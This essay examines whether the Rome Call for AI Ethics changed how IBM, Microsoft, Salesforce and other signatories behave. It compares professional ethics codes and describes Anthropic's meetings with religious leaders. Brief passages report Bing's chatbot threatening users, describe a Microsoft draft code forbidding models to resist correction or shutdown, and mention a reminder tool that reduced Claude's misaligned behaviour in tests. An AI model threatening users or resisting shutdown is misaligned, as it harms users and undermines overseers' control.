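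IBM denied breaking its word. A spokesman told Wilding that the company no longer offered general purpose facial recognition. He said the platform would help to identify suspects, was not for mass surveillance, and could not accept video, which systems that pick faces out of a crowd normally need. The defence depends heavily on the words "general purpose". Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and ‘general purpose’ fear* reports the accusation that IBM had abandoned its earlier commitments.

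It is harder to say whether the contract is contrary to the Rome Call, which asks for regulation of facial recognition but does not ask anyone to stop selling it. A company can support regulation and still bid for police contracts. But the contract is hard to reconcile with what John Kelly of IBM told the audience in Rome on the day of the signing. According to Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, he said that IBM put AI ethics before profits and did not provide its technology to just anyone who would pay for it.

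Wilding quotes campaigners from Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK who attacked IBM over its 2020 promises on facial recognition. None of them mentioned the Rome Call. IBM's letter to Congress contained a definite promise that they could cite against the company, even if IBM had left itself a loophole.

### Microsoft after the signing

In January 2023, GeekWire asked Smith in *Tech gets religion on AI* whether Microsoft's development teams were really applying the Call's principles when they made choices. He said they were, every day, and pointed to the company's own Responsible AI Standard, which he said Microsoft had adopted the year before.

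When Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, it also announced that it would withdraw tools that supposedly read a person's emotions from the face, and would make customers apply for access to its facial recognition. Decisions that turn away customers count as evidence of changed behavior, and these fit the Call's principles of impartiality and privacy. But Microsoft credited them to the Standard, whose first version dates from 2019, before the Call was signed.

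The Rome Call also says that people must know when they are dealing with a machine. Microsoft published guidelines in November 2018, before it signed the Rome Call, that told makers of chatbots to be open about using bots. Its later assistants identify themselves as AI, but so do those of OpenAI and Google, which haven't signed. Microsoft has followed this rule, the most testable sentence in the Rome Call, but signing probably made no difference to what it did.

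But Microsoft also cut staff who worked on responsible AI. Smith was in Rome on 10 January 2023 to renew the company's support for the Call, and eight days later Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts. In March, the newsletter Platformer reported that the cuts had included the remaining members of a team that helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had about 30 people in 2020. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said its overall spending in the area had grown.

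In February 2023, Microsoft hurried to release a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, to get ahead of Google. Its signature on the Rome Call and a recent trip to the Vatican did not slow the launch. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a *New York Times* reporter that it loved him, and Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. The Rome Call's principle that "AI systems must be able to work reliably" is vague, but the chatbot did poorly by any reading of it.

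Kahn also noted on the day of the signing that neither company had said whether it would police what customers did on its cloud services. Microsoft has since written an *AI code of conduct* that forbids customers to use its AI services in any way that can harm individuals, organisations or society. In August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services the next month, after protests by its own staff. Smith thanked the newspaper and told employees that the company had refused for more than two decades to help with mass surveillance of civilians. The decision agrees with the Call's principle of privacy, and its cause is unusually well documented because Smith named it.

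### Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce

The later signatories also had their own principles. Cisco published a responsible AI framework in 2022 with six headings: transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy, security and reliability. When Cisco signed the Call in April 2024, inclusion was the only one of the Call's principles missing from that list.

Three weeks before signing the Call, Cisco launched a group of large employers to study how AI would change computing jobs and what training workers would need. The group's first report, published that July, found that AI would change about nine in ten of the jobs studied to a high or moderate degree. This work fits the Call's section on education well, but it began before Cisco signed, and the group included the non-signatories Google and Intel as well as the signatories IBM and Microsoft. That August, Cisco cut about 7 percent of its staff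 while moving money into AI and cybersecurity. Companies restructure for many reasons, so I would not count this for or against the Call.

Qualcomm is the hardest to assess because it mostly sells chips, and other firms decide what to run on them. For years before it signed in June 2025, it had promoted chips that run AI on phones, arguing that this keeps personal data with its owner. That helps both privacy and Qualcomm's sales. In October 2025 it announced chips for data centres, with a Saudi state-backed AI company as the first customer. The Call has no rule about which customers a chip designer should refuse, so the sale doesn't contradict it, and Qualcomm's promise would be hard to break.

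Salesforce is the most awkward case. It signed the Rome Call eight weeks after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a podcast in early September 2025 that the company had reduced its customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. He said AI agents were doing much of the work and he needed fewer people. The company said it no longer needed to fill vacant support jobs and had moved hundreds of people into other roles.

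The cuts go against the hope in the Call's introduction that people be "supported rather than gradually replaced" by machines, but that hope is not one of the six principles. The RenAIssance Foundation's summary, which was in circulation when Salesforce signed, rules out AI whose *sole* goal is profit or the gradual replacement of workers. Salesforce could fairly answer that its agents also solve customers' problems faster. The cuts came before Salesforce signed, so they did not break a promise, though a convener might have asked about them.

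The Pontifical Academy for Life's announcement does not mention the 4,000 jobs. Renzo Pegoraro, the Academy's president, called companies like Salesforce "ideally positioned" to find concrete ways of applying the principles. Sabastian Niles of Salesforce spoke of humans and AI agents working together "responsibly, transparently, and with purpose". He also named Agentforce, the company's main AI agent product and the one that had taken over the support work, as an example of its trusted innovations.

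The timing is clearer in IBM's case. In May 2023, three years after IBM signed, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that the company would slow or stop hiring for back-office jobs that AI could do, and that about 7,800 of them might disappear within five years. He later said the savings had let IBM hire more programmers and salespeople. This may be a sensible way to run a company, but it conflicts with the hope, expressed in the Call's introduction, that AI would not gradually replace people.

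### What the signatories and the Foundation report

If the Call had changed how a company worked, the company would have every reason to say so at the Call's anniversaries and ceremonies, and there have been several. At the first anniversary, in February 2021, FAO (2021) quoted Dario Gil, then IBM's head of research, describing IBM's AI ethics work, which included a central governance framework, risk assessments, training, research and free software tools. Gil was proud that IBM had signed the Call but did not credit any of these measures to it. Some of the best-known tools date from 2018, two years before the Call.

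Gil spoke again at the Hiroshima meeting in 2024. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics* mentions the company's AI Ethics Board, its watsonx platform for building and managing AI, and its Granite models. Although the article is about the Rome Call, it traces the approach behind this work to IBM's own principles of 2018.

The clearest effect of the Call on the companies is that they promoted it. IBM organised the 2022 university summit with the Academy and Notre Dame. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Mission Report* (2024) puts attendance at more than 130 people from 40 institutions. It also records that Smith promoted three videos about the Call on his social media channels in the spring of 2022, with "thousands of views". Discussion of AI ethics was part of the Call's purpose, but these activities did not change the companies' products.

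The same report is the nearest thing to a progress report from the Vatican side. It covers October 2022 to October 2023 and lists signings, conferences, a papal audience and Benanti's appointment to a United Nations advisory body. The RenAIssance Foundation says its mission is to promote signing the Call "as a lever for the adoption of algorethics by design", but the report has no section on whether any signatory adopted it and does not describe what Microsoft or IBM did that year. The foundation has since announced more signings and agreements, including one in March 2026 with the UN-established University for Peace, but no audit of any company.

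Checking whether the signatories acted differently need not be expensive. The foundation has a small study centre that was already researching AI and migration in 2023, and it planned to interview AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that examines automated decisions. It could also have sent each company a one-page questionnaire. Paglia said at the first signing that endorsing the Call involved real "costs and industrial commitment", according to the RenAIssance Foundation's *Speeches*. Six years later, nobody has published a figure for those costs.

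### Microsoft's draft code of September 2026

The newest document to compare with the Call is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a set of rules for how AI models behave. Microsoft published it as a draft for public comment on 14 September 2026. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the company intends the 37-page code to guide models from 2027. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, it covers only the models that Microsoft builds itself, so it leaves out the OpenAI models that Microsoft also sells.

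Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways humans can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if it completes its task. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, quotes Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, describing the code as a constitution of sorts for future models. Anthropic had published a constitution for its Claude models years earlier.

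All this agrees with the Rome Call, and the draft goes well beyond the Call on control, since the Call does not mention shutting systems down. Reuters attributed the draft to growing concern in the industry about keeping powerful AI under human control. The 37 pages may mention the Call, but the draft's timing suggests that the Vatican did not prompt it. Microsoft spent five or six months on the draft, so it began in March or April 2026, six years after the signing and before Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* in May. Anthropic, which has not announced signing the Call, is a much closer model for the draft than the Vatican is.

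### Effects that no single decision would show

Defenders of the Call can object that this way of looking for effects will miss them. They can argue that a culture changes through conversations and that a company describes the ideas it has absorbed as its own, so it proves little that IBM credits its 2018 principles. Smith told GeekWire that having religious leaders in the room made him reflect more and might even change how he thought, which no company announcement would record.

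Some evidence suggests that the Call influenced employees at Microsoft. In July 2024 Benanti visited the company's headquarters to talk with Smith, and dozens of technologists and local Catholics came to listen. McClenahan quotes Ignacio Davila, who worked on AI for Microsoft Office and co-chaired a network of Catholic employees, saying the group had explored generative AI "within the framework of the Rome Call". Another employee had flown in from Dallas. For people like these, the Call seems to have connected their faith with their work, and one of them might well raise a concern in a meeting that others would let pass.

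Still, employees who cross the country to hear a friar discuss AI ethics probably already care about the subject. Smith was also speaking as a guest of the Vatican, in the week of an event there, so he was unlikely to criticize it.

If the Call slowly changes how companies think, as the cultural argument holds, its signatories should gradually diverge from similar companies that never signed, even if no single decision explains the difference. On facial recognition that hasn't happened. Amazon and Google held back without signing, while IBM signed and went back to the market. A defender of the argument with access to Microsoft's records could look for something smaller, such as a meeting where somebody quoted the Call and a product changed as a result. Smith had a chance to describe one when GeekWire asked him about everyday choices, but he talked about the Responsible AI Standard instead.

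## Do professional codes change what members do?

A professional code applies to the people who do the work, whereas a chief executive can sign the Rome Call without the company's engineers hearing about it. Researchers can therefore test directly whether a code changes its members' decisions. The best-known test on software developers found no effect. Codes have sometimes had a large effect in other professions, though mostly where breaking one could end a career.

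### The ACM experiment

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, first interviewed people about ethical decisions they had faced at work, but the interviewees struggled to recall any or seemed uncomfortable talking about them. The researchers instead collected dilemmas that programmers had posted on an online forum and added three from an older experiment on business students, for a total of 11 short scenarios. One resembled the case of a Waymo engineer who took self-driving car code home, and another the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an emissions test.

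The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, and gave them a short version with a link to the full text. For each scenario, participants then chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

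The two groups did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The result held when the researchers counted only students who had opened the code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page.

The Volkswagen scenario produced the most discouraging result. Of the 105 professionals, 42 chose to write the test-evading software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code and 21 of the 56 who had not. Under the code, members promise to avoid harm and be honest, so reading it should have helped here if it helped anywhere.

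The experiment can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. If professionals without the code split evenly on a scenario, groups of 49 and 56 would give a good chance of detecting a difference only if the code shifted answers by about 27 percentage points. On the scenario about a duty to report a problem, 71 percent of professionals who saw the code gave the more popular answer, against 59 percent of those who did not, and the students showed a similar gap. This may be a small real effect or chance, since one or two such gaps are likely among 11 scenarios even if the code had no effect.

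The control group had just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the text of the code with a general reminder. A company that says nothing about ethics might get worse answers than either group gave. The participants also faced no boss, deadline or penalty, and they reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do. They read the code only once, so the experiment can't show how a code affects people over a career, through training and colleagues. That longer-term influence seems limited in this sample, though, because only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code.

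McNamara and colleagues also asked participants whether the scenarios reminded them of news stories. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had chosen to write the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 had. The researchers suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from principles. The idea is appealing and easy to try, but Anandayuvaraj (2022), in a review also titled *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, points out that the sample was small. The study also did not randomly assign students to know about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Students who had just agreed to write the software also had a reason not to mention the scandal.

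### Having a code and enforcing it

Research on other workplaces may help explain why the ACM code did so little. In *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010) pooled about three decades of studies of unethical decisions at work and examined having a code separately from enforcing it. Having a code made no detectable difference once they controlled for other features of the workplace, but enforcing one was associated with less unethical conduct. Several factors also predicted people's behaviour more strongly than their stated intentions, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on questionnaires.

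A second meta-analysis, Schell-Busey's *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (2009), was more favorable to codes. It found that codes themselves improved decisions and conduct, as did enforcement and the support of top managers. The two results may be compatible, because companies with codes probably also tend to have managers who take ethics seriously, so a code can look useful if the analysis doesn't account for the managers.

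*Good apples in good barrels* (2020) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants read a code of conduct and then had a chance to earn extra money by breaking it. Seeing strict enforcement reduced cheating, but only among conscientious people. Participants who had a code but no information about enforcement assumed that it was weak. Most ACM members are presumably in that position, since few will have heard of an expulsion.

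### Developers at work since 2018

Newer studies mostly ask developers about their jobs, and developers talk more about bosses and deadlines than about principles. In a survey for *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of the 22 respondents who put release deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 51 practitioners, interviewed seven, and concluded that AI teams were not applying ethical guidelines well enough in their daily work. Both samples are small.

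The largest of these studies is about product managers, who decide what a software team builds next. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product roles and interviewed 25 managers. About 77 percent of those surveyed said they or their teams were unclear about what responsible use of generative AI looked like. One interviewee said colleagues seldom stop a launch because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff".

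Smith and colleagues found that people whose employers had principles, a policy on generative AI or committed leaders were more likely to report each responsible practice the study listed. The strongest association was between having a policy and adversarial testing, which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. The study described people with a policy as up to fourteen times more likely to do this testing, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood. If 5 percent of people without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43 percent of people with one did, or roughly nine times as many.

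Even a ninefold difference would be impressive if the policy caused it, but the survey can't show that, because a company that already tests its models is also likely to write a policy. These were also employers' rules, which have a manager and a budget behind them, unlike a professional society's code.

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) examined what programmers built instead of relying on self-reports. It had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's maths performance, and randomly varied the engineers' incentives, training data, awareness of bias and technical knowledge. Biased data caused most of the biased predictions. Better data helped partly because engineers who received it worked harder. This suggests that following a principle such as impartiality depends heavily on whether somebody pays for good data, which an individual engineer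 often cannot decide.

Individuals can act on ethical concerns when they choose where to work. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, nearly all from programmes that taught some ethics. On average, respondents ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six factors that mattered in a job. When respondents had applied to a company involved in something that worried them, the survey gave them examples of its conduct, and only 55 percent then said they were less likely to apply there. Many feared not finding work at all, and a code that doesn't threaten anyone's livelihood has little force against that fear.

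### Psychologists at Guantánamo

In 2015, American psychologists were worried because they now had to follow their professional association's rules to keep their livelihoods. Psychologists had played a crucial part in the harsh interrogations that the CIA and the Pentagon ran after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government needed them for legal reasons as well as for their skills. According to the Miami Herald's *New Guantánamo policy*, secret Justice Department opinions declared the CIA's methods lawful partly because health professionals were monitoring the interrogations.

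The American Psychological Association (APA) had let its members take part in national security interrogations. In 2015 David Hoffman, a former prosecutor the association had hired to investigate, reported that some of its officials had colluded with the Pentagon to keep the ethical guidance loose. That August the association's council voted 157 to 1 to bar members from these interrogations, according to a letter reproduced by APA Division 16 (2015). The new policy also barred them from working at sites that breach international human rights law, unless they were treating troops or working for the detainees or an independent human rights group. It did not cover ordinary police interrogations, an exemption that writers at Just Security debated at the time.

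The Pentagon changed its practice within months. In December 2015 General John Kelly, whose command included Guantánamo, withdrew psychologists from almost all work with detainees. They stopped observing interviews, advising on detainees' behaviour and working in the prison's mental health unit. Many American states write the American Psychological Association's ethics code into their licensing requirements, and a military spokeswoman said Kelly would "not jeopardize them losing their credentials".

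This is much better evidence of an additional effect than anything that followed the Rome Call. The rule named a specific act, the change came after it, and officials cited the rule as their reason for the change. The threat worked even though licensing boards had dismissed earlier complaints against psychologists over interrogations, apparently because Kelly did not want to rely on the boards to dismiss new ones.

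But the military gave up little by complying with the 2015 ban. President Obama had ended the harsh interrogation programmes in 2009, and by 2015 all interviews at Guantánamo were voluntary. About six psychologists worked there at a time, and psychiatrists, nurses and navy medics took over their work treating detainees. A ban in 2002 would have been a much harder test of whether the government would comply.

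The earlier history suggests that such a ban might have had some force. The Miami Herald reports that Bush administration officials relied more on psychologists than on psychiatrists, at least partly because they thought the psychologists' association was more supportive. The American Psychiatric Association had tougher rules. So professional rules mattered enough to influence which profession the officials relied on, but a strict rule in one profession could not stop them while another was willing.

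In January 2016 a senior defence official asked the association to reconsider its "blanket prohibition", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Wants Psychologists to End Ban on Interrogation Role* (2016), but it refused. Two years later some military psychologists proposed letting members treat detainees at Guantánamo again. The Intercept's *Psychologists Vote Not to Return to Guantánamo* (2018) reports that the council rejected this by two to one. The sponsors had a fair point, since the ban deprived detainees of care as well as interrogators of help. Their opponents answered that prisoners who had survived torture would not trust a therapist under military command.

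### Doctors and executions

Medicine has a similar rule against taking part in executions, and American states have found ways around it. The American Medical Association's code bars doctors from giving the drugs, monitoring the prisoner or pronouncing death. A doctor may certify a death only after someone else has declared it. The association cannot take away a licence, but in 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology announced that it could revoke the certification of members who took part in lethal injections. Many hospitals require that certification.

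In February 2006, anaesthetists' refusal to take part stopped an execution in California. A federal judge, worried that prisoners might be conscious while they died, had told the state to change its drugs or have a qualified person make sure that Michael Morales was unconscious. Two anaesthetists agreed to attend but withdrew hours before the execution, when they learned they might have to step in if Morales woke. The state could not find a replacement and called the execution off. California has not executed anyone since, mostly because of lawsuits and, from 2019, the governor's moratorium.

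States can override a profession's rules, as North Carolina did. Its medical board warned in 2007 that it would discipline doctors who did more than attend an execution. State law required a doctor to be present, and in 2009 the state's supreme court ruled that the board could not punish doctors for taking part. Other states have protected doctors by law, kept their names secret or given the work to paramedics and prison staff. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024. The doctors' rule has made executions harder to arrange but has not prevented them, and the national total rose to more than 40 in 2025.

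### What computing lacks

A profession's rule can constrain a government when members risk their livelihoods by breaking it and the government can't easily do without them. It also helps if the rule names a specific act, so that everyone can tell when a member breaks it.

| | Psychologists at Guantánamo | Doctors at executions | Software developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rule name a forbidden act? | Yes, since 2015 | Yes | Seldom |
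| Can breaking it end a career? | Yes, in many states | In principle, but many states protect the doctors | No |
| Does the employer need members of the profession? | Partly, since others could treat detainees | Partly, since prison staff can do much of the work | No |

Computing fails on all three counts, although the United States tried licensing software engineers. The national body that sets engineering exams introduced one for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after 81 people had taken it. Few people wanted the licence because employers did not ask for it.

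The ACM opposed licensing software engineers around 2000 because it thought the field did not yet know enough for a licence to guarantee good software. That argument is still strong for AI, where methods change every few months and nobody can certify that a large model will behave as intended. But a licence can help enforce prohibitions even if it can't guarantee quality. The psychologists' rule worked because a board could punish one clearly described act, however uncertain the rest of psychology might be. A computing society could forbid its members to build a particular kind of autonomous weapon, but without a licence to revoke, it could only expel them, and most programmers aren't members.

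Licensing may also be arriving too late. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) asks what a professional credential certifies once AI supplies the judgement that used to come from its holder. It suggests, among other things, making the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign. That would restore some of the threat behind a licence. But an employer who needs only a few people to sign for the work of many machines can more easily find willing ones.

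### Standards and certification

The IEEE has a code for individuals, but it also writes standards that organisations can adopt. Its standard 7000, published in 2021, sets out a process for building ethical concerns into a system's design. An organisation using it identifies the people a system will affect, works out which of their values are at stake, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through to the finished product. Benanti's term "algorethics" describes this work, which the Rome Call leaves undone. Related standards in the series cover transparency, privacy and algorithmic bias.

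A standard like this governs how a team works but leaves the decisions to the team. Two companies could follow standard 7000 faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about selling facial recognition to the police. Adoption is also voluntary. The IEEE runs a certification scheme for AI ethics, and the city of Vienna was an early customer, but the leading AI companies have shown more interest in ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all hold certificates for it.

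Such certificates add the outside auditor that the Rome Call never had. The auditor checks that a company has a system for identifying and handling risks, but does not certify that any model is safe, and can withdraw the certificate if the system lapses. A certificate probably changes a company's behavior most when customers require it before signing a contract, because the company then loses business without one. Such a requirement affects companies much as licensing affects psychologists. No customer required engineers to pass the software engineering exam.

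### Refusal by staff

AI companies can't easily do without their best engineers, so staff who refuse together have some of the leverage that a licensed profession has. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. As with Kelly's order, the cause is fairly clear, because the company had defended the contract until its staff objected.

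The effect on the Pentagon was small because other contractors took over the work, and the effect on Google did not last. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A licensing rule would have applied to the contractors' engineers too, and no single company's managers could have repealed it.

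Staff also use their power for other ends. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, whom it had just dismissed as chief executive. Altman was back within days. The employees were defending their leader and, in many cases, the value of their shares, so the episode shows how strong such a threat can be, but not that staff will often use it for ethical reasons.

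Workers lower down have much less power. In interviews for *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), organisers said the campaign against Maven had inspired them but acknowledged the risk of retaliation. One data worker felt powerless after realising that the data they had labelled might have helped to train AI weapons.

People misjudge their colleagues' concerns, which makes it harder to refuse work together. In Abdalla and colleagues' survey, 22 percent of respondents were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates privacy, but only 1 percent thought their field felt that way. On military work, 30 percent were concerned and 17 percent expected others to be. Someone who believes nobody else objects will probably keep quiet, even if several teammates privately object. Professional societies could help, even without the power to license, by asking their members the same questions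 every year and publishing the answers.

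## Do religious leaders shape AI companies, or do the companies shape them?

Some AI companies have sought moral advice from outside. Since the autumn of 2025, Anthropic has been meeting clergy, theologians and philosophers to talk about its AI model, Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI both attended a roundtable with religious leaders in the spring of 2026, and people from Meta, Google and Amazon have met Vatican officials. Religious leaders can influence AI more directly through these meetings than through the Rome Call, because they can talk to the people who train the models. The meetings also give the companies a chance to persuade the religious leaders.

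### The advisers on Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains Claude using a long document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from the model. When the company published the document on 21 January 2026, it thanked 15 outside reviewers. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, noticed that two of them were Catholic clergy. Brendan McGuire is a pastor in Los Altos, California, with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics. Paul Tighe is an Irish bishop and the secretary of the Vatican's department for culture and education. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, also reviewed the document.

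Anthropic initiated contact, at least with Tighe. The bishop told Taboada Castillo, in *Is AI Claude christian?*, that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah was "eager to talk to someone from the Catholic world". Olah wanted feedback from a Catholic perspective, and he and Tighe met informally. Olah later spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the reviewers' comments changed any wording. The company wrote in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it had sought feedback on the values in the constitution, and hoped that its newer conversations "might inform" the document's content, the values the company trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests. It did not identify any sentence that a religious adviser had changed. Outsiders can make a partial comparison, because an earlier version leaked and an Anthropic researcher confirmed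 that the company had used it in training, but this would show only what changed and not who asked for it.

Rabbi Mois Navon's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), written at Anthropic's request and dated 12 April, critiques the January text from the perspective of Jewish ethics. The critique is public, so anyone can compare it with the next version to look for signs of his influence. A match would not prove that his critique caused a change, because several advisers may have suggested the same thing, but it would be far better evidence than a name in the acknowledgements. The other advisers could publish their comments too, unless they have agreed not to.

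### What came out of the meetings

In late March 2026, about 15 religious thinkers met Anthropic to discuss the constitution. Scientific American interviewed two of them for *The pope is warning about AI*. Greg Cootsona, who runs the interfaith group AI and Faith, remembers Anthropic staff saying that the questions "have become too big for us". Green thought the company was sincere, but he found some sessions awkward and came away wondering "what do we do with this information now that we have it". Later sessions ran more smoothly, and in late April Anthropic brought in Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. It has held more than a dozen such gatherings, according to the Cosmos Institute.

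Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher who leads a University of Notre Dame initiative on ethics and AI, attended one of these meetings with other Christians. She told ABC News that staff first explained their models in plain language and then listened (*To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion*, 2026). The discussion ranged from whether humans have souls to whether eight-year-olds should learn to read with a chatbot. By the Cosmos Institute's account, it also covered whether a model facing shutdown is like a tool going silent or a creature facing death, and some of those present were visibly shaken. According to beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude's Spiritual Development*, a participant in the March meeting told the Washington Post that senior staff had become emotional about how AI development had gone up to then.

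The clearest product of these conversations is an experiment. In one session, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the mentor or sponsor who acts as an outside conscience for someone under pressure to do wrong. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions. When the researchers built it into Claude's decision-making process, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests.

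This passes more of the tests for an additional effect than anything that followed the Rome Call. The change is specific, it came after the meeting, and the company credits the meeting. But Anthropic gave no figures and described an experiment, not a feature of the Claude that customers use. It also did not know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. Testing a second tool that returns a neutral sentence would help to separate the two. The scholars who proposed the idea studied how character forms, and did not necessarily represent any faith.

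The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah is also interested in whether imitating the sacrament of confession could affect a model's understanding of itself. Green's impression is that Anthropic is "looking for what works" and may try religious ideas to see whether they improve the model's behaviour. Religious traditions can influence the model this way, but the company decides which ideas to try and what counts as working. If engineers kept only the parts of confession that raised a test score, a priest might not recognise the result.

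### The Faith-AI Covenant

Anthropic chooses the guests and the subject at its own meetings. The Faith-AI Covenant was meant to let others choose both. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on extremism and human trafficking, convened it with Precognition, the technology firm that Joanna Shields runs. The first roundtable was in New York on 30 April 2026. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the participants, along with Baha'i, Sikh, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, Buddhist and several Christian bodies. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

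Shields told the Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, that she wants the process to end in a "set of norms or principles" that companies will follow. The covenant will have no legal force, but its organisers plan for an advisory steering group to oversee the drafting, then implement and monitor some of what the roundtables decide, which is more than the Rome Call provided. It's unclear which outcomes the group will monitor, whether companies will have to give it information, or whether it will publish its findings. If the group meets companies in private, its monitoring could easily end up private too.

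The plan was to hold six more meetings during 2026, ending with a summit in Abu Dhabi. The third roundtable took place in Nairobi on 13 October, which left four meetings for the last eleven weeks of the year. According to Christian Daily International's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable* (2026), the participants included the All Africa Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya. They discussed protecting children, extremists' use of AI to recruit young people, and how well digital systems represent African languages and values. The representation of African languages and values would probably not have come up at a meeting in San Francisco. Nearly six months after the New York meeting, the Covenant was still trying to establish its principles.

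Agreement may be hard to reach. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who attended the first roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". The convener also has more to gain from AI than the Vatican does. Precognition works in AI, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX owns a stake in OpenAI. Neither fact shows that anyone has distorted the agenda, but both are reasons to publish the monitoring.

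### The dispute over the encyclical's launch

Elizabeth Dias, who covers religion for the *New York Times*, published a long account of Anthropic's outreach on 29 September 2026. Hale (2026), in *NYT*, summarises it for Catholic readers. Dias described private meetings and calls, many under nondisclosure agreements, in which the company said its models "might be conscious or have moral status". One evening in April, an executive took a group of religious thinkers to an expensive restaurant in San Francisco, and they received a thank-you note, a mug and a bound copy of Anthropic's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max".

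Vatican officials invited Anthropic to the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas* because the company seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Michael Czerny asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Olah accepted. Some Catholics were already uncomfortable about this, and Green described a "scattering of unease" in RNS's *Inside the unlikely Vatican-Anthropic relationship that's reshaping the AI ethics debate* (2026).

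A few days before the event, Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical. Its position on AI consciousness alarmed him, and he proposed that Anthropic withdraw. But he attended because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns, according to The Catholic Herald's report on the *Times* story. Two participants told the *Times* that Olah and his colleagues later privately pressed papal advisers not to rule out conscious machines. Anthropic would not discuss those conversations with the newspaper, according to 凤凰网's Chinese summary of the story, *Anthropic一直在积极游说梵蒂冈考虑人工智能意识* (2026).

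The passage is paragraph 99, where Leo writes that AI systems "do not undergo experiences", have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and lack a moral conscience. Hale presents the episode as Leo holding his ground, but it is a poor test of that. Leo had dated the encyclical ten days before the launch, so Olah's team can hardly have expected him to rewrite paragraph 99 by then. They may have hoped to influence what the advisers would say and write later. The pope's remarks to the scientists at the Vatican in October, five months after the lobbying, are better evidence that he has not changed his mind. He insisted again that machines are tools and not persons.

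At the launch, Olah said his team keeps finding internal states in AI models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". A state that functionally mirrors fear plays the role in the model's behaviour that fear plays in a person's, whether or not the model feels anything. Olah's finding is therefore compatible with paragraph 99. The disagreement is about how sure anyone can be, since Anthropic's constitution treats Claude's moral status as an open question and the encyclical treats it as closed.

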